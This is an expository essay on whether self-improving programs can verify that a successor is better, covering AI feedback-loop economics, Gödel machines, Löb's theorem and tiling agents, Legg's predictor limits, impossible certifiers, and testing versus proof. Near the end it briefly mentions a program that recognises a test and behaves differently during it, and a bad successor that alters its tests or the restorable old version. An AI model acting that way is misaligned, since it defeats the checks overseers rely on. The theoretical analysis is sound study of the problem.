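Research that produces new AI models takes in far more from outside than these experiments do. Developers collect human-made text and images, run experiments whose results they couldn't have deduced, measure how fast code runs on real chips, and buy better hardware. People choose many of the questions and judge many of the results. If an AI system writes code as part of this research, the D in the conditional bound includes everything the system later receives from it. A terabyte of new measurements could raise the bound by up to eight trillion bits, so program size is unlikely to limit progress.

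Whether the loop accelerates is a separate question, which economists can try to answer by measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network in which some quantities affect others and some paths loop back to their starting point. In its models, whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent.

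Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra research output improves AI by 0.8 per cent. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so an initial gain of 1 per cent leads to a further 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent and so on, for a total of about 1.67 per cent. AI is speeding up its own development, but the effect dies out. If the product were 1.2, each gain would be larger than the one before.

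Outside inputs can keep an elasticity low. If AI doubles coding speed but experiments still wait for the same number of chips, research output may rise much less than coding speed.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated from a rough calculation that the feedback loops in AI development were "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself, though they appeared to be strengthening.

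## Whether a program can establish that its successor is better

A program that writes a better successor gains nothing if it can't tell that successor from a worse one. Troynikov takes up this problem in the second half of his thread. According to *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, he approaches it by trying to show that the successor's complexity is no higher than the original's. The reply agrees that this must be true if the program writes its successor before observing the world, but finds it uninteresting because lower complexity doesn't make a program worse.

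The reply suggests asking instead which axioms a program reasons with, and what it can prove from them about a successor.

Some comparisons need no axioms. If "better" means lower log loss on a stored record, a program can run both predictors on the record and compare the totals. The comparison becomes hard when the score depends on observations that haven't happened yet, on computations with no known time limit, or on what the successor's own successors will do.

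### The Gödel machine

A commenter on the reply offers the Gödel machine as a counterexample to Troynikov. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two parts. One part reads inputs and chooses outputs, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other part searches for proofs. The machine's goal is a utility function, typically the expected total reward from the present step t to the end of its life at step T:

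u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof search starts from axioms stored in the machine. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the initial program is (including the proof searcher), what computing costs, what the designers know about the environment, and how to calculate the utility. A program can contain a full description of itself, as quines show, so this isn't circular. The machine then works as follows:

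1. It runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add only axioms and valid inferences, so every finished proof is correct if the axioms are.
2. Such a program can also write a candidate piece of code, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite the machine.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that running *switchprog* at a stated time gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
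4. If it finds one and the stated time hasn't passed, the machine waits for that time and hands control to *switchprog*, which may replace all the software, including the proof searcher.

Some rewrites are easy to justify. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever, but whose initial program begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might also prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

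Other proofs may take far too long to find. The initial searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs according to their probability, which falls with every extra instruction. If there are 64 possible instructions, a particular program of ten instructions has a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search could take about 10²¹ steps, or more than 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. The machine may replace this searcher with a faster one, but only after finding a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

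### What the optimality theorem leaves to the axioms

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting the new code has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The expected utility of waiting already accounts for every later rewrite that the searcher would find.

Suppose rewrite A would bring a total reward of 100 if the machine adopted it now, while another year of searching would find rewrite B. If waiting for B would bring 120, the claim that adopting A beats continuing to search is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. If the year's delay would reduce that total to 90, adopting A is correct even though B is the better program.

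The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments no rewrite can be proved better, and that a machine with limited time and memory can't benefit from improvements it can't prove within those limits.

The theorem also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly state that a lever will deliver an enormous reward next year, the machine may correctly derive that it should drop everything else and wait beside the lever. The machine can use its observations in proofs, because one instruction turns the current contents of its memory, including inputs, into a theorem. But it still needs axioms that connect those observations to future rewards. The theorem likewise depends on the utility function, which the machine may replace only if the replacement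 is better according to the old one.

Schmidhuber is untroubled by improvements that the machine can't prove, because "humans cannot do much either" in such cases. *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses a simple score to show that a machine that requires proof misses infinitely many improvements. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 and stops when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Proving that q improves on p requires proving that p scores 0, which for some programs means proving that they run forever. No sound proof system can do this for every program that runs forever. If one could, we could settle the halting problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never stops.

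### The Löbian obstacle

Proving that a successor is better becomes harder still when the successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announces their paper, defines "tiling" agents as ones that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The most straightforward way to formalise these agents runs into an obstacle.

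Suppose program A controls a railway and changes a signal only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the change can't cause a collision. A has written B, which finds proofs faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before handing over the railway, A must prove that B will never cause a collision. It can see from B's code that B changes a signal only when T proves the change safe. To conclude that the change really is safe, A needs the following for every change x that B might make:

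if T proves "x is safe", then x is safe

This looks harmless, and A seems to rely on it whenever it acts. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove a statement of this form only if it can already prove "x is safe". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the theorem as

□(□p → p) → □p

where □p means that p is provable. Its example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One might expect to be able to prove at least that *if* the hypothesis is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem implies that anyone who proved this from T could also prove the hypothesis itself from T. If the hypothesis is in fact false, T would then have proved a falsehood.

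Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system T containing basic arithmetic proves "if p is provable in T, then p". If we add the assumption that p is false, the enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove p. This is equivalent to the enlarged system's consistency, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's result, is inconsistent. T therefore contradicts "p is false", so T proves p.

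A can therefore approve B only by proving in advance that every change B might make is safe, which requires A to do B's work. A would face this obstacle even if B were an exact copy of A, with the same complexity and speed, so the obstacle does not depend on program size.

Adding an axiom doesn't solve the problem. If A's axioms are T plus the statement that everything T proves is true, A can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses A's own stronger axioms. If a system had an axiom stating that everything the system itself proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, similarly become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves. The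 paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

Real programs look only for proofs up to some maximum length, which only partly removes the obstacle. For a fixed limit, T can prove the self-trust statement by checking every proof up to that length, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with the limit. A single argument for all limits would avoid the checking, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends Löb's theorem to that case, so the same obstacle applies.

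The Gödel machine has the same difficulty if its new code will keep rewriting itself on the basis of proofs. Schmidhuber addresses the worry about destructive later rewrites by having the machine make the first rewrite only if it is provably useful with all the later ones taken into account. To prove that, the machine has to reason about rewrites it hasn't found yet, and it can't assume that a rewrite with a proof is a good one. Code that only presses a lever avoids the problem because it never acts on another proof.

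### Partial remedies

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the statement that everything Tₙ proves is true. A program that uses T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. The hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another program that uses T₀. A longer chain barely lengthens the program, since starting from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ adds only the few bits needed to write the number. Each successor can prove less than its maker, though the lost theorems may never matter for a practical task such as running a railway.

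*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions found by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that activating the next is justified, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered these constructions only a partial answer.

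*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests the simpler remedy of letting the second agent think but not act. On the railway, B would search for proofs, and A would check each one before changing a signal. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it, so A would get most of the benefit of B's speed. But A's proof checker and its rule for acting must stay fixed, which limits the code that the system can rewrite.

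Later work looked for conditions under which agents can approve successors like themselves. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that some proof-based agents can do so in environments with a particular causal structure, where they can prove certain convenient properties of the environment. Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with this observation, but notes that he didn't prove that such agents would approve similar successors. It sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

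### Predictors that no one can prove to be powerful

The Löbian obstacle concerns a successor's reasoning. Legg found a limit on proving how well a successor predicts, and here program size does matter.

A program can go through every proof from a fixed set of axioms, in order, until it finds one that a particular predictor has a reach of at least 1,000, meaning that the predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. The program then prints that predictor and stops. Suppose the axioms and the search instructions take 900 bits and the number 1,000 takes another 20. Any predictor the program prints then has a complexity of at most about 920 bits. But by Legg's earlier theorem, a predictor with a reach of 1,000 must have a complexity of at least 1,000 bits minus a constant. If that constant is 50, the predictor would need at least 950 bits, which contradicts the limit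 of about 920. The program therefore never finds such a proof, provided the axioms don't prove false statements about predictors.

The same is true for every larger n, because the search program's length grows only with log n, while the complexity that the predictor needs grows with n. Legg modelled the argument on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He estimates that the limit is around 1,000 for reasonable axioms and machines.

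Outside information removes the ceiling on a successor's complexity, but not this limit. Even if someone gave the program a predictor with a reach of a million, the program couldn't prove that the predictor has that reach without new axioms. For example, an axiom giving the number of programs of up to n bits that print digits forever would let the program prove that Legg's predictor works, but the program would have to accept that axiom without proof.

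Many smaller improvements are easy to prove. Suppose a predictor p never learns the binary digits of π. Let q predict the next digit of π as long as the observations match π, and switch permanently to p's predictions at the first mismatch. Then q provably learns π and everything p learns. A program could repeat this for √2, e and other numbers, proving an improvement each time without ever proving a reach of 1,000.

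Legg concludes that people will have to develop very general prediction methods mainly by experiment, because the theory of such complex predictors becomes too difficult and eventually impossible.

### No universal test for improvement

*The Self-Improvement Problem* considers any automatic check, whether or not it uses proofs. Its certifier is a program V that takes the code of the current program p and of a proposed successor q, and always outputs "accept" or "reject". V should accept q exactly when q scores higher than p.

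Use the same score as before, 1 for printing 1 on the input 0, and let p be a program that prints 0. Now write q so that, on the input 0, it runs V on p and q itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If V accepts q, then q prints 0. It scores no higher than p, so V has accepted a successor that isn't an improvement.
- If V rejects q, then q prints 1. It scores higher than p, so V has rejected a genuine improvement.

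V fails either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can obtain its own text, which it needs to run V on itself. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

A search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals fails too, because the list can contain a proposal that behaves in whatever way makes the search program's choice wrong. Letting V flip coins doesn't help either. If V errs at most a third of the time, a second program could work through every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that V accepts, and accept whenever that probability is at least half. The second program would be a perfect certifier, which can't exist. Keeping V's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorems don't apply to checks that consult a person.

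The guarantees return if running time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose the score counts only what a program prints within a fixed number of steps, and the certifier considers a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The certifier can then run them all and pick one that scores higher, if there is one. The trick fails here because q would have to run the whole search inside itself, which would exceed its own time limit.

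However, the certifier then guarantees only the time-limited score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a chain of successors in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the chain looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the time limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
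| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each version speeds up one task and stops solving another. This involves no attempt to trick the certifier, and the versions differ only in one stored number, so their complexity hardly changes. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. If slow answers are useless to the users, though, the measured score is the right one and the loss doesn't matter.

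The impossibility proofs are about the worst case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* says they do not rule out self-improvement or useful checks in restricted settings. It also acknowledges that the result about certifiers is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Schmidhuber had already considered that theorem and thought it irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

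### Testing instead of proof

A program can also try its successor out. Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying programs did this with what he called the success-story algorithm. From time to time, the algorithm checked whether past self-modifications had led to faster reward over the program's life, and undid those that had not. He reports that these programs solved a complex task in which they could observe only part of their surroundings.

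Suppose a predictor answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and its successor 92 per cent. On 10,000 new questions, each measured rate will almost certainly be within one percentage point of the true rate, which is enough to show that the successor is better. The test requires no axioms about the successor's code. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the test is based on the successor's answers and doesn't depend on any assumption about its proofs.

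But the result holds only for questions like those in the test. A successor that does well on this year's questions may fail on next year's, and more testing on the old questions won't reveal that. Schmidhuber adds that fully testing a program's lifetime behavior takes a whole lifetime, whereas a proof might predict the outcome in advance.

Rare failures are also hard to exclude. If a successor passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand cases. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests. Rare failures matter far more in a program that runs a railway than in one that plays chess.

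Choosing among many candidates makes a test less reliable. If 1,000 programs guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will typically get about 66 right, though none is better than chance. On a new set of questions, that program would probably get about 50 right. A system that keeps reusing the same test will tend to select programs that happen to suit that test. A program that can recognise the test can also behave differently during it.

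Small risks also add up over a chain of successors. If each approval has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 100 generations is 63 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over a million generations, the risk per approval would have to be about one in a hundred million. This accumulation of risk is the best argument for proof in long chains. The argument is weaker when later tests can catch a bad successor and the previous version can be restored, but that requires that the bad successor cannot alter the tests or the old version.

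Proof doesn't provide certainty about a physical machine either. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all hardware makes errors, so the most realistic Gödel machine would prove only that statements are true with a certain probability. The proofs also depend on axioms about the environment, and the evidence for those axioms is usually observation.

A self-improving program can use both proof and testing. If it rewrites a subroutine to run faster, it may be able to prove that the new version returns the same outputs as the old one for every input. To find out whether a new way of predicting the weather is better, it has to wait and compare the predictions with the actual weather.
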